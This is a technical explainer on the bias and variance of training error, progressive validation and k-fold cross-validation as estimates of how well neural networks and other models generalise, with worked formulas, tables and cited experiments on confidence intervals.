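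Stability is harder to check. The theorem requires that removing one training example changes the prediction at a new input by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/√n, measured as a root mean square. One-nearest-neighbour regression, the simplest interpolating method, just misses this condition when labels are noisy. Removing an example affects only the inputs closest to it, a share of about 1/n, but the change there does not shrink, so the root mean square is of order 1/√n. (An appendix by Iyengar and colleagues puts it at 1/n and counts the method as stable, but the calculation squares the 1/n share, which should enter only once.)

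Training error gives valid intervals only if the prediction on the removed example itself also changes by less than order 1/√n. Deep networks look much less stable than that. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores for CIFAR-100 imply that removing an image from the training set lowers the chance of classifying it correctly by at least 9 percentage points on average, even if scores of 0.25 or less count as zero. For 50,000 images, 1/√n is 0.45 percentage points, so the change is at least 20 times as large, although one dataset of one size cannot establish a rate.

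Some interpolating networks may be stable. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for stability in networks that fit the training data with the smallest possible weights. If such a network has stability ε, the gap between its training loss and true loss is, with high probability, at most about ε ln n plus a term of order 1/√n. The training loss is zero, so a small gap means that the true loss is nearly zero too. This kind of stability is therefore impossible when the labels are very noisy, let alone random.

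There is also no experimental support for extending the theorem to deep networks. Neither the 2024 preprint nor the same authors' conference poster, *Is Cross-validation the Gold Standard to Estimate Out-of-sample Model Performance?*, includes a neural network. The preprint tests ridge regression, nearest neighbours, forests and a few simple decision rules. The poster reports results for the same kinds of model and warns that training loss can "overfit under complex models".

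### Training in a single pass

Developers of large language models have mostly avoided the problem by using each piece of text only once. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) describes a single pass over a large web corpus as the usual assumption in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The software computes the loss on each new batch before using it to adjust the weights. The network has not yet learned from the batch at that point, so the batch serves as held-out data.

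Blum, Kalai and Langford, in *Beating the Hold-Out*, analysed this kind of estimate under the name progressive validation. In their version, the developer trains a model on some initial data, tests it on one new example, adds that example to the training set, retrains, and goes on to the next. With f₍ₜ₋₁₎ as the model just before it learns from example t, the estimate after T examples is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\mathrm{prog}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(f_{t-1}(x_t), y_t\big)$$

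The T results are not independent, because later models depend on earlier test examples. But each example is independent of the model it tests, so given everything that came before, the difference between the loss on that example and the model's true error averages zero. These differences are therefore uncorrelated and tend to cancel out. Blum and colleagues proved that the Hoeffding inequality applies just as it does to an ordinary hold-out set of T examples, and that the variance is no larger than with a fresh test set of the same size.

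These guarantees apply to the average true error of the T successive models, so the procedure of Blum and colleagues returns a combination that picks one of those models at random for each prediction. Practitioners keep the last network instead, and if the network has been improving, the progressive estimate is higher than the last network's true error.

Suppose the true loss after t steps is L + c·t^(−a), a common approximation for language models. The average loss over a long run of T steps is then about L + c·T^(−a)/(1 − a). With L = 2, a = 0.3 and a final loss of 2.50, this average is 2.71. Averaging over only the last tenth of the steps gives 2.51. A shorter window lags less but is noisier because it contains fewer examples.

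The loss logged during a single pass therefore differs from the training error. Measuring the training error would require running the finished network over the whole corpus again, and the result would be optimistic to the extent that the network had memorised particular passages. Even the logged loss is somewhat less independent of earlier training if the corpus contains the same document many times. Duplicates can also harm the model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) devoted 10% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) to repeated documents and found that loss on separate text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats.

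*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) used single-pass training to study image classifiers, most of which see their data many times. This was before language models made single-pass training routine. The paper compared two networks after the same number of steps. One reused a fixed training set, and the other got fresh examples at every step. The first network's true error equals the second's plus a difference that the paper calls the bootstrap error.

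In experiments on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with many architectures, the bootstrap error was small. A network that learned quickly from fresh data also tended to generalise well when trained on reused data. But training error was still not a good estimate, because according to the paper, the gap between training and test error can be large even when the bootstrap error is small. The loss logged while training on fresh data would be a much better guide, but a developer with enough data to train that way would not need to reuse any.

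### What happens when the data repeat

From the second epoch (pass through the data) onwards, the network has already learned from every batch, so the logged loss is no longer a held-out measurement. The resulting bias may be small at first. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) combined ordinary next-word prediction with filling in masked words. With four passes through the data, validation loss fell throughout training for every mixture of the two, but with 128 passes, models trained mostly on next-word prediction overfitted. Training loss can be biased even while validation loss is falling, because it can fall faster, but if validation loss starts to rise, the two have clearly diverged.

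In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Validation loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs, then rose while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached this minimum in fewer epochs. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the validation loss of a 100-epoch run was lowest at epoch 16 and rose steadily afterwards.

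With very little text, overfitting starts sooner and is severe. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) used 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. For a model with 336 million parameters, validation loss reached 4.89 at about epoch 5 and rose to 7.61 by epoch 32. Replacing some of the input tokens at random lowered the epoch-32 loss to 6.87. Each result came from a single seed.

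The number of epochs after which repetition becomes harmful also depends on how the developer trains the network, as Min showed with a fixed pool of one billion tokens. Choosing a better batch size moved the best epoch for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 8 to 20. Further changes, including cutting the documents into new sequences each epoch, moved it to 32. For a model about a tenth of the size, the best epoch went from 40 to 112 and then to 240.

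Choosing a batch size by training loss would have led to the wrong choice in two of Min's comparisons. Late in training, the large model had a lower training loss with batches of 512 sequences than with batches of 64, but its best validation loss was higher, at 3.124 against 2.977. Batches of 16 also led to a lower training loss and a higher validation loss than batches of 64.

Diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked words, also overfit, but later than models that predict the next word. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that validation loss eventually rises for any model size and amount of data. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found that the rise comes later with more data and sooner with a larger model. It also found that performance on practical tasks usually starts to decline much later than validation loss starts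 to rise.

### Why logged training loss can exceed validation loss

Developers often see a training loss that is higher than the validation loss, which seems to contradict everything said so far about optimism. True training error is rarely too high on average. Suppose that training finds the network f̂ with the lowest training loss in its class, and let f* be the network in the same class with the lowest true error. Then

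$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\mathrm{train}}(\hat f)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\mathrm{train}}(f^*)\big] = \mathrm{Err}(f^*) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Err}(\hat f)\big]$$

The first step holds because f̂ fits the training set at least as well as f* does. The equality holds because f* does not depend on the training set, and the last step holds because no network in the class has a lower true error than f*. Real training may stop short of the minimum, so the result is not guaranteed for every network, but it does hold for any network whose training error is zero.

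When the logged training loss is higher than the validation loss, the usual explanation is that the software logs something other than training error. Part of the difference arises because the logged value is an average over the epoch, during which the network is still improving. If the true loss falls steadily from 1.20 to 0.80 during the first epoch, the logged average is 1.00, while a validation run at the end of the epoch gives about 0.80. The effect is largest early in training, when the network improves fastest.

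Dropout and augmentation make the training task harder than validation, which runs without them, and stronger settings widen the difference. Training error measured with them on is therefore not a measure of how the finished network would do on its original training images.

Label smoothing and mixup change the training targets. Label smoothing makes each target slightly uncertain. With ten classes and a typical setting, the target is a probability of 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. A network that outputs exactly these probabilities has a training loss of 0.50, the lowest possible. If validation uses the ordinary labels, the same probabilities give a loss of −ln 0.91, or 0.09. The network could therefore be equally good on training and validation images and still have a training loss about five times its validation loss.

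Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions. For a mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog, even a perfect prediction of the proportions has a cross-entropy of 0.61. Mixup also lowers the logged accuracy, because a blended image has no single correct class.

For a fair comparison, the developer can compute the training error directly, using the same kind of labels and the same loss as in validation. A random sample of the training set as large as the validation set is usually enough. If the training loss is still clearly higher than the validation loss, then most likely either the validation examples are easier, or the validation set is small and the network did well on it by chance.

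## In which direction is cross-validation biased, and by how much?

Cross-validation usually overestimates the error of a network trained on all the examples, because each model trains on only (k − 1)/k of them, which is half with two folds, 80% with five and 90% with ten. Nachum and colleagues likewise describe the bias as typically positive. Its size depends on how much the held-out examples would have improved the network.

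### Calculating the bias from a learning curve

A learning curve gives the true error as a function of the number of training examples. Researchers usually fit a power law to it:

$$\overline{\mathrm{Err}}_n = \alpha + \eta\, n^{-a}$$

Here α is a floor that no amount of data would get below, η sets the scale, and the exponent a determines how steeply the rest of the error falls. Training on (k − 1)/k of the data multiplies the second term by (k/(k − 1))^a, so the bias is

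$$\mathrm{Bias} = \big(\overline{\mathrm{Err}}_n - \alpha\big)\left[\left(\frac{k}{k-1}\right)^{a} - 1\right]$$

The table gives the average cross-validation estimate when the true error is 10% and the floor is zero.

| Exponent | 2-fold | 5-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 10.5% | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| 0.35 | 12.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.62 | 15.4% | 11.5% | 10.7% |

Leave-one-out has almost no bias of this kind. With 1,000 examples and an exponent of 0.35, its average estimate is 10.004%.

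The first two exponents are the ends of the range that Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured for deep networks in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). Some curves are steeper. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) reports an exponent of about 0.62 between 900 and 9,000 images, and the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) mentions a study with exponents of 0.3 and 0.7.

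Some of these exponents come from experiments that changed the network's size with the amount of data, whereas cross-validation normally keeps it fixed. Hestness and colleagues mostly looked for the best network size at each amount of data, which gave an exponent of 0.128 for translation. Two networks of fixed size had exponents of 0.30 and 0.36, but their curves also had a floor, which does not contribute to the bias. If the floor makes up two-thirds of a 10% error, an exponent of 0.36 gives five-fold cross-validation a bias of only 0.3 points, about the same as an exponent of 0.12 with no floor.

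The bias is also small when the dataset is very small or very large. With very little data, a network does hardly better than guessing, so holding out a fifth of the data changes its error little. With a great deal of data, the error is already close to the lowest it can reach.

### Pretrained networks and small datasets

Many developers with small datasets start from a network already trained on ImageNet or a similar collection. They either retrain all of its weights (fine-tuning) or freeze the earlier layers (the backbone) and train only the last one. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports learning curves for both approaches. The table applies the bias formula to the paper's fitted curves for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-100. It covers datasets of 5,000 images (50 per class) and 40,000 images (400 per class).

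| Training | Exponent | Error, 5,000 images | Five-fold bias | Error, 40,000 images | Five-fold bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.41 | 57.8% | +5.0 | 27.9% | +2.1 |
| Pretrained, all weights retrained | 0.57 | 33.4% | +2.8 | 18.9% | +0.9 |
| Pretrained, last layer only | 0.35 | 41.0% | +1.3 | 32.4% | +0.7 |
| Random weights, last layer only | 0.84 | 83.0% | +0.9 | 79.3% | +0.2 |

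Pretraining cuts the bias by more than half on the larger dataset because much less of the fine-tuned network's error depends on the amount of data. This holds even though its exponent is steeper than that of the network trained from scratch. The network in the last row, which has random frozen layers, has the steepest exponent but the smallest bias, because more images would barely reduce its error. Pretraining alone doesn't make the bias negligible, since fine-tuning on 5,000 images still leaves nearly three points.

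Hoiem and colleagues warn that small changes in the measurements can change the fitted floor and exponent a lot, even when the curve hardly moves. They prefer a more stable quantity, the data-reliance β, which is roughly how much the error increases when a model is trained on a quarter of the data instead of all of it. The bias is then about 0.12β for five-fold cross-validation and 0.05β for ten-fold. Hoiem and colleagues suggest that training one model each on the full dataset, a half, a quarter and an eighth may be enough to estimate the curve. A developer could then use the curve to estimate the bias and subtract it from a cross-validation estimate.

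Differences in data-reliance can also change which of two networks cross-validation favours. Hoiem and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one network has an error of 25.3% when trained on the full dataset and a data-reliance of 4.6, while the other has an error of 25.2% and a data-reliance of 8.4. Five-fold cross-validation would estimate their errors at about 25.8% and 26.2% on average, and so favour the first network, even though it is slightly worse when trained on the full dataset.

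More folds reduce this bias, but smaller test folds have drawbacks. Kearns's *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation* examines how much data to hold out in a single split when the held-out data is used to choose a model's complexity. The task was to learn a pattern of alternating segments on a line from 5,000 examples, with 30% label noise. With 10 segments, holding out anything from 10% to 50% worked almost equally well. With 100 segments, 50% was clearly too much. Holding out about 10% was nearly optimal in every case, including one with 500 segments.

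### When more data makes a network worse

The bias can change sign if training on more data makes the final model worse. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained Transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to translate German into English. They trained networks of many sizes for 80,000 steps on either 4,000 or 18,000 sentences. For some network sizes, the test loss was higher with 18,000 sentences. In a similar experiment with noisy CIFAR-10 labels, quadrupling the number of images did not help convolutional networks of certain sizes, although much smaller and much larger ones improved.

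Adding training data can increase a network's test error. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that test error tends to peak when the dataset is about the largest that the training procedure can fit almost perfectly. At that size, essentially only one solution fits the data, and fitting every noisy label makes its predictions worse on other inputs. With fewer examples, many solutions fit, and training can find one whose other predictions suffer less. Adding examples to a smaller dataset can therefore bring it to the size at which test error peaks.

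*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same effect in a simpler model, where the size of the bias is easy to calculate. Suppose there are 100 independent, normally distributed features, the noise variance is 1, and the squares of the true coefficients add up to 1. The model is fitted by least squares, using the solution with the smallest norm when several fit equally well. With 105 examples, its average squared error on new data is 26. In five-fold cross-validation, the fold models train on 84 examples and have an average error of 6.8, so the estimate is far too low. With 130 examples, the final model's error averages 4.4, but the fold models train on 104 and average 34.3, so the estimate is far too high. Both biases arise because the error peaks when the number of training examples is close to the number of features.

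In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured learning curves for a range of standard methods on 72 tabular datasets, repeating each measurement 25 times. Error rose significantly somewhere on about 11% of the curves, and 4.4% had a peak followed by a recovery. For linear discriminant analysis, a classical linear method, 37.5% of the curves had a peak, usually where the number of examples was close to the number of features.

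For a small fully connected neural network, 18.1% of the curves rose somewhere. After standardising the input features (rescaling each to mean zero and standard deviation one), only 2.8% did, below the 5% that the statistical test could produce by chance. On a broader set of 265 datasets, standardising reduced the share from 21.1% to 9.4%, so it did not remove the problem everywhere. These figures overstate the risk for cross-validation, which is affected only by rises between (k − 1)n/k and n examples.

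Yan and colleagues traced most of the neural network's peaks to dataset sizes that left only one or a few examples in the last batch of each epoch, which disrupted training. Cross-validation can cause this problem by changing the size of the training set. With 1,001 examples, five folds and batches of 32, four of the five fold models train on 801 examples and end every epoch with a batch of one, while the final model, trained on all 1,001, ends with a batch of nine.

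For larger networks, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models and vision transformers, perhaps because of early stopping and similar practices. Nakkiran and colleagues had not seen more data hurt a network when training stopped at the best moment, but they knew of no reason why it couldn't. A reversal of the bias is therefore most plausible for a network that barely fits noisy labels and trains without early stopping.

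### When the fold models and the final model train differently

The learning-curve calculation assumes that the fold models and the final model differ only in the amount of training data. In deep learning, the training schedule often differs too. With batches of 50 images, 50 epochs take 1,000 steps on the full set of 1,000 images, but 800 steps on the 800 images used to train a fold model. If the network is still improving after 800 steps, the fold models are worse because they have both less data and fewer steps, so cross-validation is more pessimistic than the learning curve implies. A learning rate that falls according to the step count would also end at a higher value in the fold models.

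If every model trains for 1,000 steps, they all get the same number of updates, but the fold models go through their images 62.5 times instead of 50 and may overfit more. Neither choice is right in general. Nakkiran and colleagues tied the learning rate to steps so that they could compare datasets of different sizes, while Hoiem and colleagues chose a schedule separately for each training set. If a developer tunes the schedule on the fold models and reuses it for the final model, it may suit 800 images better than 1,000, and the final model would then gain less from the extra data than the learning curve suggests.

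Early stopping can push the estimate in the other direction. If the developer keeps the weights from the epoch with the lowest error on the left-out fold and reports that same error, the result is optimistic. Some epochs score well partly by chance, and the minimum favours them. Suppose that a network's true error is the same at ten late epochs, and that chance moves each measured error independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The lowest of the ten would then be about 0.8 points too low on average. Successive epochs usually make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect may be smaller. But a bias of this size would exactly offset the 0.8 points of pessimism in the earlier five-fold example, and the estimate would look accurate by luck. (The same mechanism operates on a larger scale when a developer compares many configurations.)

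A separate stopping set for each fold model avoids this, but a final model trained on all the data has no held-out images for deciding when to stop. The developer can set aside a stopping set again, which leaves fewer images for fitting the weights, or follow Hoiem and colleagues. They chose the schedule and the last epoch by training on two-thirds of each training set and checking on the remaining third, then retrained on the whole set for the same number of epochs. Cross-validation can assess this procedure if every fold model goes through both stages, which takes two training runs per fold.

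Stopping the fold models early but training the final model to the end is riskier. If the final model overfits during the extra epochs, its true error may be well above the cross-validation estimate, even though it trained on more data.

### When the fold models become the final model

Some developers never train a final model. They keep the k fold models and average their predictions. The fold models then no longer have less data than the model in use, but cross-validation still measures them one at a time, and the average usually does better. For squared error, with g₁, …, g_k as the fold models' predictions for an example with label y, and ḡ as their mean,

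$$(\bar g - y)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(g_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(g_i - \bar g)^2$$

The more the fold models disagree, the more cross-validation overestimates the error of their averaged predictions. Testing the averaged predictions on the original folds would not help, because each example was used to train k − 1 of the k models.

*Cross-tested Aggregated Hold-out*, Rynkiewicz's paper at the 2026 ESANN conference on neural networks, compares the cross-validation error with the error of the averaged model. The task was to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. Rynkiewicz used about 3,500 images for five-fold cross-validation with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and kept about 32,000 for testing. He trained each fold's model for 100 epochs and kept the weights with the lowest error on the left-out fold. The table gives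 mean squared errors.

| Image size | Cross-validation | Cross-testing | Averaged model on the large test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 0.486 | 0.455 | 0.449 |
| 512 × 512 | 0.313 | 0.312 | 0.307 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 0.260 | 0.282 | 0.282 |

The cross-validation estimate of error was about 8% too high for the smallest images and about 8% too low for the largest. Two opposing biases could produce this pattern, since the benefit of averaging makes the estimate too high and choosing the best epoch on the scored fold makes it too low. Chance may also have contributed to the low estimate. The five fold errors for the largest images ranged from 0.219 to 0.303, giving their mean a rough standard error of 0.017, and the gap was only 0.022. For the smallest images, the gap was more than three times the corresponding standard error.

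Rynkiewicz's remedy, cross-testing, tests the whole cross-validation procedure. It splits the data into five outer folds and sets one aside. On the other four, it runs a complete five-fold cross-validation, using each inner validation fold to decide when to stop training that fold's model, and averages the five models. It then tests the average on the outer fold, which played no part in training or stopping. Repeating this for every outer fold and averaging the five results gives the estimate in the third column.

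These estimates were within 2% of the averaged model's error at all three image sizes. They should be slightly pessimistic, because the inner models train on 64% of the data and the models in use train on 80%. The ratio between the two is the same as in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. The evidence comes from one sample of images and one type of network, so the close agreement may partly be luck. Cross-testing requires 25 training runs in addition to the five that produce the model in use. Rynkiewicz recommends it mainly for datasets of moderate size.

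## How much does a cross-validation estimate vary, and can that be measured?

Suppose a developer tests a finished classifier whose true error is 10%. On 400 new examples, the measured error has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. On 80 examples, the standard error is 3.4 points. A developer who has only 400 labelled examples and holds out a fifth of them for testing therefore has a standard error of 3.4 points. Five-fold cross-validation tests on all 400 examples, 80 at a time, with the aim of reducing the standard error to 1.5 points.

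Averaging five results that each have a standard error of 3.4 points gives a standard error of 3.4/√5, or 1.5 points, only if the results are independent. The fold models here train on 320 examples each, and any two of them share 240. If the dataset contains an odd cluster of examples that makes one fold model less accurate, it will probably raise the errors of several together. Each fold also tests one model and helps to train the other four, so an unusual fold affects every result.

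Even very small correlations matter because there are so many of them. The 400 losses form 64,000 pairs in which the two examples come from different folds. If the losses in each of these pairs had a correlation of 0.003, the variance of the average would nearly double, and the standard error would rise from 1.5 to 2.1 points.

### Stability and covariance

Nachum and colleagues separate these effects by splitting up the mean squared error of cross-validation, measured against the true error of the final model f. With Ê₁ and Ê₂ as the average losses on two of the folds, they obtain

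$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\mathrm{CV}} - \mathrm{Err}(f))^2\big] = S + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat E_1, \hat E_2) + \frac{v}{n} + R$$

The term v/n is ordinary sampling noise, where v is the variance of a fold model's loss on a single new example. In the opening example v is 0.09, which gives the 1.5 points. The covariance measures how far the results of two folds rise and fall together. S is a quantity that Nachum and colleagues call squared loss stability:

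$$S = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{Err}(f_{-i}) - \mathrm{Err}(f)\Big)^2\Big]$$

S is based on the difference between the average true error of the fold models and the true error of the final model, so noise in the test results does not affect it. S is at least as large as the square of the bias from training on fewer examples, and it also includes any variation in that difference between datasets.

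The remainder R is small if the true error hardly changes between training sets, but when data are scarce, the variation must be very small. Suppose there are 400 examples, five folds and an error of 10%, and the true error varies between training sets with a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points. The limit that Nachum and colleagues prove for R is then almost as large as the sampling noise. When the true error hardly changes between training sets, a large S guarantees a poor estimate, because the covariance can never be negative enough to cancel S.

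### Two learners at opposite extremes

One of their two test cases is a learner that tries to recover an exact linear rule. Each input is a list of d whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, where q is prime, and the label is the remainder when a weighted sum of these numbers is divided by q. The learner picks at random among all the rules that fit its training examples. Any wrong rule mislabels a fraction 1 − 1/q of the inputs, so no wrong rule is nearly right.

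With d = 90, q = 101 and 100 examples, the final model is almost certain to be perfect. In five-fold cross-validation, each fold model trains on 80 examples, which are too few to determine 90 weights. Nearly all the fold models therefore learn a wrong rule, and the estimated error is about 99%. Leave-one-out trains on 99 examples and almost always gets the right answer. S dominates the error here, and more folds are better.

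The other case is the majority rule, which ignores the inputs and always predicts the label that was more common in training. If the labels are fair coin flips, its true error is 50% whatever the training set. S is therefore zero, and the estimate's error comes only from sampling noise and covariance.

Suppose 100 training labels split evenly, and the rule predicts whichever label is in the majority. When leave-one-out removes an example, that example's label falls into the minority, 49 to 50, so the rule predicts the other label and gets the example wrong. This happens for all 100 examples, so the estimated error is 100%. With coin-flip labels, an even split has a probability of about 8%, which is enough to make leave-one-out very inaccurate on average. The table applies the exact formula of Nachum and colleagues to 100 such labels.

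| Estimate of the majority rule's error | RMS error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Independent validation set of 100 examples | 5.0 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 6.4 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 7.0 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 7.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 15.0 |

### Worst cases and the choice of k

The majority rule also gives a lower bound on the error of cross-validation for every empirical risk minimiser, meaning any procedure that returns the model with the lowest training error in its class. If every example has the same input and a coin-flip label, the model with the lowest training error predicts the majority label, whatever else the class contains. So for every such procedure, there is a distribution on which the mean squared error of cross-validation is at least of order √k/n, whereas an independent validation set of n examples would achieve order 1/n.

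For some learning rules, the error of the cross-validation estimate is of order k/n, no better than testing on a single fold, apart from a constant factor. Nachum and colleagues constructed a rule that counts the 1s among its training labels and switches between always predicting 0 and always predicting 1 each time the count rises by √(n/k). For this rule, the covariance between two folds' results is about a sixth of the variance of one fold's result, whatever fraction of their training data the folds' models share.

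In a follow-up, *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (May 2026), Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger worked out the constants. For the majority rule, three folds minimise the covariance in large samples, but two folds minimise the total error, because the covariance has a weight of 1/2 with two folds and 2/3 with three. Even with two folds, the mean squared error is about 1.64 times that of an independent validation set of n examples. The √k/n bound differs from 1/n by only a constant factor if k stays at five or ten, but it rules out the 1/n rate when k grows with the dataset, as it does in leave-one-out.

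The follow-up also shows that cross-validation of the majority rule is more accurate with fewer folds, although some older error bounds imply the opposite. Those bounds are based on stability, meaning how rarely the rule's prediction changes when a fold is removed. With fewer folds, each fold is larger, so removing one changes the prediction more often.

A deep network on ordinary data resembles neither extreme, and no single k is best for every network and dataset. In the learning curves of the previous section, a true error of 10% and an exponent of 0.35 gave a bias of 0.8 points with five folds and 0.4 with ten. If the covariance is negligible, the RMS error on 400 examples is about 1.7 points with five folds and 1.5 with ten, so doubling the number of training runs reduces it very little. With 10,000 examples and the same true error and exponent, sampling noise falls to 0.3 points, and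 the RMS errors are about 0.9 and 0.5. Bates and colleagues likewise suggest using more folds as the dataset grows. However, each training run also takes more computation on a larger dataset.

### Why no unbiased estimate of the variance exists

A single dataset gives a developer one cross-validation estimate, which doesn't show how much the estimate would vary across datasets. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no estimate of this variance computed from the losses on the n held-out examples is unbiased for all distributions.

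With m = n/k examples in each fold, they write the variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\mathrm{CV}}\big) = \frac{1}{n}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

Here σ² is the variance of a single loss, ω is the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and γ is the covariance of two losses in different folds. An unbiased estimator would have to be a weighted sum of products of losses, since variances and covariances are themselves averages of products. But the expected product of two losses is their covariance plus μ², where μ is the expected loss. Let a, b and c be the total weights on squared losses, products within a fold and products between folds. The expected value of the estimator is then

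$$a\,\sigma^2 + b\,\omega + c\,\gamma + (a + b + c)\,\mu^2$$

a, b and c must equal 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n to match the variance, and these fractions add up to 1. But a, b and c must add up to 0 to get rid of μ², so no such estimator exists.

Intuitively, the cross-validation average is a single draw, and one draw isn't enough to estimate how much such averages vary. Losses on an independent validation set are uncorrelated, so their scatter can be used to estimate the variance of their average, but the scatter of cross-validation losses doesn't measure an error that all the fold models share. Bengio and Grandvalet point out that drawing new folds from the same examples doesn't solve the problem, because the new results are not independent of the old ones.

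The theorem doesn't rule out estimators that have a small bias or that are unbiased under extra assumptions. How much the bias matters depends on γ. Bengio and Grandvalet ran ten-fold cross-validation on linear regressions with 30 features. Without outliers, γ contributed a great deal to the variance in small samples and little in large ones. When they added outliers, γ contributed about as much as σ², even with 20 examples per parameter. Ignoring the covariances would then underestimate the variance by an amount comparable to the variance itself. The theorem also applies to the difference between two algorithms' errors on the same folds, so a small lead in cross-validation is weak evidence that one algorithm is better, especially if the developer picked the leader from many candidates.

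### Confidence intervals

The usual 90% interval treats the n losses as independent. Bates and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression with 90 examples and 1,000 features, only four of which affected the label. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 90% coverage. In a linear regression with 20 features, coverage was poor until the dataset reached about 400 examples.

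Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) proved in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* that almost the same interval is valid in large samples if its target is the average true error of the k fold models. A quirk of the dataset that makes all the fold models worse also raises this average, so the interval doesn't have to allow for it. But nobody deploys the fold models one at a time. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) discusses central limit theorems for this target and for the procedure's average error at the fold models' training size. Neither target is the true error of a model trained on all the data.

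The proof requires a form of stability. With a fixed number of folds, the loss on a new example must depend less and less on the particular training set as the dataset grows, apart from a shift that is the same for all examples. Deep networks may have difficulty meeting this condition. Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks had nearly identical true errors but misclassified partly different test images. Bayle and colleagues treat the random seeds as fixed, so their theorem does not cover the variation that seeds cause in practice.

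Bayle and colleagues' intervals also come with no guarantee at any particular sample size. Intervals with such a guarantee exist, but they can be far too wide to use. In a ridge regression experiment by Bayle and colleagues, the narrowest interval with a guarantee was 91 times as wide as the widest of their own.

Bates and colleagues instead measure the error of cross-validation directly, using a method they call nested cross-validation. (Nested cross-validation for tuning hyperparameters is a different procedure.) They set one fold aside and run cross-validation on the rest, which gives an estimate Êrr. They also train one model on all of the rest, with true error Err, and test it on the fold they set aside, which gives an average loss ē. Then

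$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}} - \mathrm{Err})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}} - \bar e)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e - \mathrm{Err})^2\big]$$

Both terms on the right can be estimated from the data. The squared difference between the cross-validation estimate and the held-out result estimates the first, and the sampling variance of the held-out result estimates the second. The average of these estimates over every fold and many random divisions into folds determines the width of the interval. This method doesn't contradict Bengio and Grandvalet, because it uses extra models trained on smaller subsets and estimates the error of cross-validation on a slightly smaller dataset.

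In a second simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, nested intervals missed the true error 13% of the time, compared with 28% for ordinary intervals, and were about 1.5 times as wide. But Bates and colleagues used ten folds and 200 random divisions, which takes 20,000 training runs. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) aims to reduce the computation for a type of model that already takes far less computation to fit than a deep network.

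### The Munich benchmark

In the largest comparison of such intervals, *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) tested 13 methods on 19 regression and classification problems with tabular data. They generated 500 datasets for each combination of problem, learning algorithm and sample size, from 100 to 10,000 examples, and used 100,000 further examples to approximate each model's true error. Real datasets are rarely large enough for this, so 18 of the 19 problems used simulated data. For seven of those 18, they fine-tuned a language model on the rows of a real table and used it to generate new rows.

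They first screened the methods with linear models, decision trees and random forests, discarding any whose 95% intervals covered the true value less than 85% of the time on average or were about twice as wide as necessary. Bayle's intervals passed but were somewhat too narrow. The intervals reliably covered the average error of the fold models at every sample size. But for models that kept improving with more data, they covered the final model's error less often as the dataset grew, for the same reason as in the random-forest experiment of Iyengar and colleagues.

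A simple correction, the "corrected resampled-t" method, worked better. It trains on a random 90% of the data, tests on the other 10%, and repeats this with new random splits at least 25 times. If 25 results were independent, the variance of their average would be 1/25 of the variance between them. The method replaces 1/25 with 1/25 + 1/9, where 1/9 is the ratio of test examples to training examples, which almost doubles the standard error. The correction has no rigorous proof, but its coverage was good across sample sizes.

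For datasets of about 100 examples, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation with five folds and at least 25 repetitions, or a "conservative" method that estimates the variance by comparing results from separate halves of the data. For larger datasets, they recommend the corrected resampled-t method, or the conservative method with fewer repetitions. Three of the regression problems had features such as extreme outliers or strongly correlated inputs. Every method did badly on these under squared error, and they were analysed separately.

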